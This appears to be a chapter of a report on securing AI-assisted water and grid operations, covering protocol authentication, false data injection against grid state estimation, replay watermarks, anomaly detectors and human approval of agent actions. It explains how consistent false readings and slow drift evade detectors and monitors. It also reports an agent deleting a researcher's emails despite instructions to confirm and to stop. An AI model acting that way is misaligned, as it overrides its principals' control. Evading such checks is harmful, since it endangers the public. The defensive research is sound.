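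Commands to the equipment are often the least secure part of the system, because many industrial protocols, the message formats that controllers use, do not verify who sent a message. Modbus, which the controller maker Modicon introduced in 1979, is a typical example. A Modbus message that changes a setting contains the device's address, a write code, the number of the memory location and the new value. It has no field that proves who sent it, so a PLC carries out any correctly formed command from any computer that can reach it. This was reasonable when the wires stayed inside a locked building and controllers had little computing power to spare. On a connected network, an intruder who can reach the PLC can change the chlorine dose without going through the agent or the operator's screen.

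Modbus and DNP3 both have secured versions. Modbus Security sends the same messages through TLS, the encryption that protects websites, and requires both ends to present certificates. The certificate can include a role, so that a PLC lets the historian read values but not write them. DNP3, which is common in North American power and water systems, has an extension called Secure Authentication. When a critical command arrives, the field device sends back a random number, and the control centre must answer with a code calculated from that number, the command and a secret key. Replaying a recorded command fails because the device picks a new number each time. If the answer is wrong, the device ignores the command.

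An old PLC cannot run these versions, but a utility can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway accepts only authenticated messages from the network and passes them to the PLC as plain Modbus over a short cable. It can also block writes to settings that nobody should change remotely, but someone who plugs into the cable can still command the PLC. The gateway also needs updates, and if its certificate expires unnoticed, the operator may lose remote control of the pump.

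Full replacement takes years. Controllers often stay in service for 15 years or longer, and both ends of a link have to support the secured version of the protocol before the utility can require it. The utility has to schedule the work for when it can stop the process, then test it, and someone has to manage the keys afterwards. It makes sense for a small utility to start by using a gateway to protect the few commands that could hurt people, such as those that change the chlorine setting.

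These signatures show who vouched for something and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. If a maintenance worker records a bearing failure under the wrong pump, the engineer will sign the export, the contractor will verify the signature and the model will learn from the incorrect record. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the record with the repair invoice or the pump itself.

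## Checking whether sensor readings are true

A sensor that is worn, badly calibrated or under an attacker's control can put a valid signature on a false reading, so an operator also has to compare readings with other evidence. Power grids have more meters than they strictly need, so their operators have relied on such comparisons for decades. The mathematics behind these comparisons also shows which false readings they will miss.

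### How a grid operator estimates the state of a network

Grid operators need to know how much power is flowing on every line. Software can calculate this from the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines meet. The voltage at each bus rises and falls many times a second, and its angle is how far this cycle is ahead of a reference point. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that lag. The control centre usually infers the angles from power meter readings, a process called state estimation. In a simplified model known as DC power flow, state estimation starts from the equation z = Hx + e.

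The table defines the symbols and applies them to an example in which three equally accurate meters measure the power on the same line.

| Symbol | Meaning | Three meters on one line |
|---|---|---|
| z | The m meter readings | 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 megawatts |
| x | The n unknown state variables, where n is at most m | The true power on the line |
| H | A grid of numbers, m rows by n columns, that converts any state into the readings it should produce; it depends on the network's layout and the lines' electrical properties | A column of three ones |
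| e | The meters' errors | Unknown, typically around 0.1 |
| W | The meters' weights, each equal to 1 divided by the variance of that meter's error, placed along the diagonal of a square grid | Three equal weights |
| x̂ | The estimate of x | The average, 10.0 |
| r | The residual, or actual readings minus expected readings | 0, 0.1 and −0.1 |
| τ | The alarm threshold | 0.245 |

The software then calculates:

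```
estimate:    x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz
residual:    r = z − Hx̂
alarm if:    ‖r‖ > τ
```

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse, and ‖r‖, the residual norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. The first line is a weighted least-squares estimate, which finds the state that best fits all the readings and gives more weight to more accurate meters.

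For the three meters, the residual norm is √0.02, or about 0.14. The operator chooses the threshold τ to limit false alarms. If the meters' only errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 megawatts, a threshold of 0.245 causes a false alarm on 5% of sets of readings. If the first meter breaks and reads 3 megawatts too high, the estimate rises to 11.0 and the residual norm to 2.45, ten times the threshold.

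### False readings that agree with one another

The alarm depends on false readings disagreeing with true ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can avoid any disagreement. Let a be the amounts the attacker adds to the readings and c the error the attacker wants in the estimate. If a = Hc, the estimate moves by exactly c and the residual does not change:

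```
new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)
             = z − Hx̂
```

The altered readings match a possible state of the grid, so comparing them with one another does not reveal the tampering. In the three-meter case, the attacker adds 3 to every reading.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual norm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 (honest) | 10.0 | 0.14 | No |
| 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 (first meter altered) | 11.0 | 2.45 | Yes |
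| 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 (all altered) | 13.0 | 0.14 | No |
| 13.0, 13.1, 9.9 (third meter protected) | 12.0 | 2.57 | Yes |

The attacker has to know H and alter the right readings before they reach the estimation software. In a longer journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that neither is easy. Normally only control centres have the current network configuration, which changes with every outage and maintenance job, and many meters are in guarded substations.

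The number of meters an attacker must alter may not be a major obstacle, however. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), an attacker who knows H can always succeed with m − n + 1 meters, which means all three in the small example. Far fewer can be enough in a large network, because each meter depends on only a few state variables. In the 2009 simulations of a standard test network with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, altering 10 meters was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one variable.

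The DC model ignores some of the physics of a real grid, so an attack based on it is less precise on a large network. The nonlinear equations of the full AC model help the defender, but *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that an attacker who knows the estimated state can still get past them. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that under the AC model too, residual checks cannot reliably reject readings that stay close to a physically possible state. An attacker can learn what such readings look like from past data, without a map of the network, which is another reason to guard the historian and any copies of it.

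The false estimate causes harm when people or software act on it. If the estimate shows spare capacity on a line that is already full, a dispatcher may send more power down that line. According to the 2011 paper, experienced operators may notice something odd before they act. An AI system that adjusts power flows by itself removes that chance to catch the error unless it has some other check.

### Protected meters and independent measurements

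A grid operator can block every attack of the form Hc by securing only a well-chosen set of meters, as Bi and Zhang (2013) showed in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, any change to the state must alter at least one of their readings. For the three meters on one line, protecting one is enough. Finding the smallest sufficient set takes a lot of computation on a large network, but Bi and Zhang's faster approximate method did almost as well as the exact one.

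A utility that cannot afford the full set can start with its weakest points. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) describes a security index based on how many readings an attacker must alter at once to avoid detection. A low index means the attacker needs to compromise only a few meters.

In the last row of the table, the protected meter still reads 9.9 while the others read about 13. The alarm sounds, but it doesn't show which readings are right. A long-standing clean-up routine removes the reading with the largest residual, here the protected meter's at −2.1, and runs the estimate again. Without that reading, the two false ones agree almost perfectly and the estimate settles at 13.05. The software must therefore be configured with which meters are protected. Even then, someone should inspect the line, because a protected meter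 can break.

Sensor readings can also be checked against physical laws. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, give the example of three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines. In the DC model, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3. If the meters show 40, 30 and 5 megawatts respectively, at least one is wrong, or a breaker has opened and the rule no longer applies. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, in simulations of four test networks, a detector using both data and such loop rules separated normal from attacked readings better than one using data alone. An attacker who knows the grid's measurement matrix, H, exactly can satisfy the loop rules too, so they are most useful against attackers who have only approximated it.

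The waterworks can do something similar with the volume of water in its 50-square-metre hilltop tank. Suppose one flow meter shows 0.06 cubic metres a second entering and another shows 0.02 leaving. After ten minutes, the tank should hold 24 cubic metres more and its level should be 0.48 metres higher. If the level gauge has not moved, the gauge or a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking.

An attacker who falsifies the level reading would also have to alter a flow reading to pass this check. That takes little extra work if all three instruments report through the same PLC, so the number of sensors matters less than the number of separate systems an attacker would have to compromise. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to validate an AI system's output with vibration, temperature or voltage readings and with their own senses. For example, an operator can look into the tank to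 check the level without relying on data sent over the network.

### Test signals that expose replayed readings

An attacker can record normal sensor readings and replay them while the real process goes wrong. The replayed readings agree with one another because they were once true. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that, under some conditions, a residual detector flags replayed data no more often than live data.

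As one remedy, the controller can add small random changes to its commands, which engineers call a watermark, and check that they appear in the measurements. The waterworks could vary its pump speed by a few per cent in a secret pattern. The controller could then detect a recording of old flow meter readings because it would not show the current pattern.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) tested the idea on a robot arm whose controller relied on a camera that also measures depth. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the secret signal and none without it. In the 29 runs where it caught the replay, the median delay was 1.23 seconds and there were no earlier false alarms.

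A water tank responds much more slowly than a robot arm. Raising a flow of 0.10 cubic metres a second by 5% for one minute adds 0.3 cubic metres, which lifts the level by 6 millimetres. Ripples could hide that change, so the utility should look for the pattern in the flow reading. The signal also disturbs the process it protects, and a stronger signal is easier to detect but degrades control more. The method misses some false readings, because an attacker who adds a constant amount to the live measurement leaves the pattern in place.

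### Attacks learned from past readings

Attackers can train a neural network on past measurements to generate false ones that look normal. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that these networks learn the regular patterns in the data but tend to smooth out each meter's random error, so the false readings fit the physics too well. In the three-meter example, three readings of exactly 13.0 would have a residual of zero, which real meters seldom produce.

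Only large residuals trigger the usual alarm. Liu, Wu and Liu added a second threshold to flag unusually small ones, and set both thresholds using normal data alone. In simulations of networks with 14 and 118 buses, the two-sided test caught between 89% and 99% of the false readings from three kinds of learned attack, with about 4% false alarms. The usual test caught at most 5%. The new test adds almost no computation because the software already calculates the residual.

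A 4% false-alarm rate may still be too high for a control room, since running the estimate once a minute would produce about 58 false alarms a day. In a separate test, detection fell from nearly 100% to 70% when the meters' errors were correlated instead of independent. The study also left out attackers who adapt to the lower threshold, for example by adding realistic noise.

Li and colleagues studied attacks small enough to hide within meter noise. Some errors in the estimated state barely change any reading, so a tiny alteration to the readings can cause a large error in the estimate. In one simulated attack, the estimated state was off by more than 5% while the residual stayed low. Their detector, which tracks the part of the readings that the network's physics does not explain, detected such attacks on networks of up to 118 buses. It worked until the noise reached about 1% of the grid's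 reference value, roughly the normal level for the precise meters they simulated. Beyond that, none of the methods they compared could reliably tell an attack from ordinary variation. The test was severe because the attacker could generally alter every meter and had plenty of past data to learn from.

### Anomaly detectors on a real plant

Most plants have nothing like the grid's equation for checking readings. An anomaly detector instead learns from past data what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered recorded data to imitate attacks and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day with one decision every 30 seconds.

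The table shows the share of moments with altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged, when the alterations were mild enough to keep readings within the plant's permitted range. The statistical methods include principal component analysis (PCA), which models how sensor readings normally rise and fall together.

| Imitated attack | Statistical, real plant | Statistical, simulator | Neural, real plant | Neural, simulator |
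|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drifts slowly and drops out at times | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Related sensors shift together | 100% | 100% | 2% | 41% |
| Small setting changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 100% | 1% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A neural detector that catches every drifting reading in a simulation may catch few of them in a real plant. Even a low detection rate can reveal an attack, since flagging 10% of a long attack can produce several alarms.

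Each detector also has blind spots that follow from what it measures. One that measures how fast readings change misses a constant offset, which leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. It even rates a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, whose readings always fluctuate a little. Blakely therefore advises against relying on several detectors that measure the same kind of quantity. A simple limit alarm, which sounds when a reading leaves its permitted range, raised no false alarms but hardly ever caught attacks that kept readings within that range.

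These results favour the older methods partly because the sodium plant ran steadily almost all the time. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better at plants that often start up, shut down or change products. Demand at a waterworks peaks in the morning and evening, so it should test a detector on its own data before buying. The simulated attackers also did not try to learn how the detector worked and avoid it.

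### Slow drift and AI that learns from the readings

Normal operation changes as pumps wear out, seasons pass and customers move in. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect five detectors on SWaT, a small water treatment plant that researchers use for security experiments. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of normal training data. On later normal data, four of the five detectors flagged about 80%, which is too many false alarms for any operator to work with.

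Regularly updating a detector's baseline of normal readings can keep it current, but a long enough attack then becomes part of that baseline. Shi and colleagues tested hourly updates based on the previous 12 hours of data, pausing them when alarms were frequent. On SWaT, only one detector had not needed updating. With updates, its chance of ranking an attacked moment as more suspicious than a normal one fell from 89% to 52%, barely better than guessing. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, updating only where normal scores had clearly shifted worked better on average than updating always or never.

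An attacker can evade a check that compares readings over 12 hours by changing them slowly. If an intruder lowers the reading of the town's tank gauge by one centimetre a day, the change within any 12-hour window is half a centimetre, which looks like noise. After 100 days the gauge reads a metre low, enough to defeat the tank's overflow rule. To catch such drift, the utility can keep a fixed reference from a day when someone measured the level by hand and compare the gauge with a new hand measurement every month. At the first monthly check, the error would be about 30 centimetres.

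False readings also do lasting damage when they enter the training data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and then added readings from real attacks, labelled as normal. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1, deducting for both missed attacks and false alarms. When the added readings amounted to 1% of the original training data, the score of the best detector, a neural network, fell from 0.88 to 0.44. PCA started lower, at 0.81, but never lost more than 0.05, even when the added readings amounted to 10%. However, it missed 31% of attacked readings even with clean training data, so its stability doesn't justify relying on it alone.

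An AI system that acts on readings makes the baseline harder to establish, because its decisions change what is normal. Li and colleagues warn that AI-driven dispatch can shift a grid's operating conditions enough for small attacks to look like legitimate fluctuations. A utility that introduces such a system should record when the system changes its behaviour, so that staff can tell a new pumping schedule from a failing gauge. It should also keep disputed readings out of training until someone has determined which instrument was wrong.

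The town's agent could be misled in the same gradual way. If the main chlorine meter slowly began to read low, the agent would propose a slightly higher dose each week, and each proposal would look reasonable compared with the last. The drums would empty faster than expected from the reported chlorine level, and a weekly test of tap water with a handheld kit would show the true concentration. If the test and the meter disagree, the agent should stop proposing doses, and the operator should check the current dose by hand before leaving it in place.

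## Human approval: where it helps and where it fails

Several of the protections described above leave the final decision to the town's operator, including whether to accept a dose based on an unchecked supplier email. Experiments on people in similar positions suggest that the operator's approval provides much less protection than it seems to, unless the utility asks for it sparingly and gives the operator something to check the proposal against.

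### Approval, supervision and later review

A person can step in before, during or after an action. With approval, nothing happens until someone agrees. With supervision, often called human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can interrupt it. With later review, someone reads the record and reverses any mistakes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend all three kinds of control point.

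The choice depends on how soon harm follows and whether anyone can undo it. The town's agent could close maintenance tickets subject to a weekly review, because a wrongly closed ticket is easy to reopen. The learned controller that fills the hilltop tank could run under supervision, but if it turned the pumps to full when the water stood at 3.5 metres, the operator would have only about ten minutes to notice and stop them. The chlorine dose needs approval beforehand, because nobody can recall water that people have already drunk.

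Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match such arrangements to infrastructure tasks. They accept full automation within preset safety limits where people are too slow, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. They recommend human supervision for routine operation and human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service after a failure. They want people to set the goals and limits for any AI used in a crisis. A single plant may use several of these arrangements at once. They base their argument on law, standards and crisis research, and the paper includes no trial of the scheme.

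### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval.

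Murali Bisa, who designs AI systems for utilities, proposes a scale for the electricity industry in T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*. The last column applies it to the waterworks.

| Level | Who does what | Bisa's examples | At the town utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything | None given | The operator works out the dose from the drum label |
| 1 | AI advises, a person acts | Spotting anomalies, sorting alarms | The agent reports that a pump is vibrating more than usual |
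| 2 | AI prepares an action, a person approves it | Switching plans, sending out repair crews | The operator accepts a proposed dose, which goes to the PLC |
| 3 | AI acts, a person can override it | Pre-approved cases of isolating a fault and restoring power | Software closes a supplier's remote connection after a suspicious login |
| 4 | AI acts alone | Barred on anything connected to the bulk grid | None |

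Bisa also says AI recommendations must never go directly to controllers, but does not explain how AI could then carry out a level 3 action. A utility would have to work this out for each action, perhaps by letting the AI trigger a fixed routine that already exists inside the plant.

Each action should have its own level of human approval, since one agent may advise on pumps, prepare doses and close tickets. The level should also depend on the size of the action. A 2% dose change and a 50% change use the same tool, but only the larger one could make people ill within a day. Some actions are also reversible only for a limited time. The agent can cancel a chemical order until the lorry leaves, and the operator can correct a wrong dose harmlessly only until the treated water reaches the first house.

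### Who decides when to ask

Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval, as the May 2026 guidance recommends, because an agent that has misjudged an action will probably also misjudge whether to ask. If an agent accepts a forged email that describes a tripled dose as routine, it will also classify the change as routine. Scoring an agent on how quickly it finishes gives it a further incentive to ask less often.

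Telling the agent to ask for approval is not enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Nothing outside the model enforced the instruction. At the waterworks, the policy server should store the list of actions that need approval and refuse those calls until a person approves them.

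Agents can still ask for help when the rules don't require it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises Anthropic usage data suggesting that agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. These check-ins are a useful addition to the fixed list.

Writing good rules in advance is harder than it sounds. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

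Those who decided every action themselves blocked 60% of the excess actions, and those who decided with the model's help blocked 54%. The group with standing rules blocked only 40%. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Some excess actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so some people may have approved them because they liked the idea. All the late recruits also joined the standing-rules group, which weakens the comparison. Still, a utility would do well to have its software block actions it would always refuse, such as the agent writing to a PLC, and keep "ask" for cases in which a person has something to add.

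### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It leads them to miss problems because the system gave no warning (omission errors) and to follow wrong recommendations (commission errors).

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how correct and incorrect computer advice affected 120 medical students prescribing drugs in simulated cases. Correct advice reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on task complexity and interruptions. Incorrect advice increased missed errors by about a quarter to a third, compared with no advice. The students followed false alerts more than half the time.

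Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, and even less to waterworks.

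Other studies have found less bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The town's operator resembles those experts, but the radiologists were also experts doing something close to their usual work.

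Small obstacles can also discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help and were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. If an operator can accept a dose with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it, they will accept some bad doses they would otherwise have refused.

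It is therefore unsafe to treat the operator as a second, independent barrier. If the agent were wrong in 1% of its proposals and an operator working alone missed 10% of wrong doses, multiplying the two rates would suggest that one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and still gets approved. But an operator who has just read a confident wrong answer may miss far more than 10%.

### When adding a person improves the decision

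*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, uses AI agents to find and analyse newer studies of generative AI and covers 420 papers. Both report Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. A positive figure means the person and AI did better together.

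| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second figure for 2026 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few of the newer studies tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely in both analyses.

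In the 2024 analysis, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

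On an ordinary day, the town's agent may well calculate a dose more reliably than a tired operator. But if someone has forged the supplier's email, the operator who can read the drum label is the better judge. These experiments mostly measured average performance, so they provide little direct evidence about attacks, but they suggest that the operator helps most when they have evidence the agent lacks.

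In the 2026 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. The operator could read the strength from the drum and leave the arithmetic to software, which is a better use of both than having the operator review a finished answer.

### Approval fatigue

Most data on how people respond to agents' permission requests come from programmers, whose agents ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of such requests. By August of that year, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

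The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that human approval is failing, because if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* nevertheless treats the figure as an admission that human approval is not working as designed. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they evidently do read when the question is about the whole job.

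Anthropic also tested human approval directly, using 1,053 paid professional testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The true gap between the testers and the automated check may be smaller, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was about to make the automated check its default. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed, so requiring both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

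In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the automated check missed 17%. It receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the material the agent has read, so hidden instructions in an email cannot reach it directly. At the waterworks, this would also prevent it from detecting that a dose was based on a false figure in the email. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

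Fatigue affects careful people too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than others, so warning staff may not be enough. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found through interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 that scrutiny also varied with time pressure and trust in the agent.

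Some users stop answering approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, so some of them have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent. This can be sensible for code in a test folder, where an interruption usually comes in time.

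Users also can't judge many approval requests from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on pairs of tasks that had the same request and command, but only one task in each pair was dangerous. Reviewers that read only the text blocked both alike. Reviewers that could see the command's observed effects let less harm through and blocked fewer harmless tasks.

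### Reviewing 10,000 requests or 200

Suppose the utility's agents make 10,000 requests in a year and 10 are harmful. A reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. The utility can send the reviewer every request or only the 200 with the highest potential impact, which we assume for now include all 10 harmful ones.

| | All 10,000 reviewed | 200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
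| Harmful requests rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 2% of 9,990, or about 200 | 2% of 190, or about 4 |
| Rejections that are right | 7 of 207, or 3% | 7 of 11, or 64% |
| Work at two minutes per request | 333 hours | Under 7 hours |

The reviewer stops the same seven harmful requests in both cases, but when every request goes to review, about 29 of every 30 rejections are mistakes. Colleagues will complain about the delays, and the reviewer will learn that their suspicions are nearly always wrong. When most rejections are correct, people have a reason to take the next one seriously.

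The table overstates how well review works for the longer queue, because it assumes that the reviewer is as alert for the last request as for the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. If fatigue halved the catch rate to 35%, a reviewer who checked all 10,000 requests would stop three or four harmful ones. At the rate Anthropic measured late in long sessions, the reviewer would probably stop one or none.

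The benefit of the shorter queue depends on how well the utility's rules sort the requests. If the rules put only six of the ten harmful requests among the 200, the reviewer will catch about four, which is still slightly better than reviewing the full queue at a 35% catch rate. If the rules find only five, the two approaches catch the same number. The utility can test its rules by having someone examine a random sample of the other 9,800 requests each month, although so few harmful requests will seldom turn up in a small sample. It also needs limits on doses and pumps that apply without any reviewer, because three of the ten harmful requests get through even when the sorting is perfect.

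### What a reviewer needs

An agent's explanation is weak evidence, because an agent that relied on a forged email will repeat the email's figure. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on joint performance, but the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. They recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

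For the chlorine dose, the operator would first read the strength from the drums and type it in. Ordinary software would calculate a dose from that figure before the screen showed the agent's proposal beside it. If the forged email had led the agent to propose three times the usual dose, the two numbers would clearly differ. The screen should also show the current dose, the source of each figure and the expected chlorine concentration at the tap.

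When a problem has no single right answer, offering reviewers several plans may keep them more involved than asking them to approve or reject one. GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes as one of the first AI decision tools in a grid control room, offers operators several ways to relieve an overloaded network and leaves them in full control.

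The operator also needs enough time. A proposal for Thursday's delivery can wait until someone has walked to the drums. Silence should never count as approval, so if nobody answers, the old dose should stay in force. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reducing fatigue through breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long jobs. Operators also need regular practice at setting doses without AI, so that they can still judge its proposals.

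Authority to refuse means little if the operator is penalized for refusing. Even with the short queue, about four of the 11 rejections are mistakes, and a manager who counts them against the operator will soon see fewer rejections, including correct ones. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from the approval. A utility with three employees can't always separate those roles, but it can require a second person to confirm a large dose change by phone.

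Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. Otherwise, an operator who rejects a dose of 6 units may get a proposal for 5.8 a minute later. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the operator may only be tired.

A utility can measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the proposals and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. These test proposals must have no route to the PLC. Review times that fall while approvals stay constant are another sign of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the same records could be used to judge employees. That would bring back the pressure the utility was trying to remove.

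### Are people too slow?

Tom Alrich, a consultant, argues in Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure* that AI should only advise. He proposes four rules for infrastructure. An AI model may never make an operational decision itself. The person it advises must face no deadline after which the model decides. The model may not object if that person decides nothing, and no company policy may require the person to accept its recommendation. Alrich leaves decisions that take milliseconds to relays and PLCs, which follow fixed logic.

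Others think this asks too much of people. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace industry, calls reliance on a human in the loop a fallacy when agents process thousands of data points per second. A reviewer who has to find a deviation of 0.05 millimetres in a log of 10,000 lines will end up approving without really checking. Tidwell would have people supervise the rules and limits instead of individual actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same problem oversight saturation and notes that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. Attackers add to the pressure. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) urges security leaders to rethink oversight before machine-speed decisions outpace human control.

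Much of this disagreement disappears when routine decisions are considered separately from urgent ones. The town's agent proposes a new dose a few times a month, and an hour's delay does no harm, so Alrich's rules suit it well. An intruder moving through the office network may need only minutes to reach the operator's screen. If the software that detects this at 3 a.m. can only message someone who is asleep, its warning will go unread until it is too late to respond.

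The best answer to the speed objection is to authorise certain defensive actions in advance. People decide calmly what the software may do and under which conditions. The software then acts at once and alerts a person, who can reverse the action. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend that agents' permissions shrink automatically when the agents behave unexpectedly. Bisa's level 3 also confines AI to scenarios that people have approved beforehand.

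| Defensive action at the waterworks | Authorise in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent's credential | Yes | The PLCs keep running on the last approved settings |
| Close the suppliers' remote connection | Yes | The plant doesn't need it from hour to hour, and staff can reopen it |
| Block new dose settings from the network | Yes, for a few hours | The current dose stays suitable until the chlorine or the water changes |
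| Stop the main pumps | No, apart from the float switch | The tank could run low during a fire |
| Erase and rebuild the operator's computer | No | Staff would lose their screen and the evidence |

Here, an action is reversible if the plant can tolerate it even when the alarm was false, which depends on the circumstances. Closing every remote connection at night could lock out the only employee on call, so the utility needs another way to reach the controls, even if that means a half-hour drive. Blocking new settings would keep a dangerous dose in place if the intruder had already entered one. Before blocking them, the software should compare the current dose with the last one a person approved. The second chlorine meter must stay active throughout.

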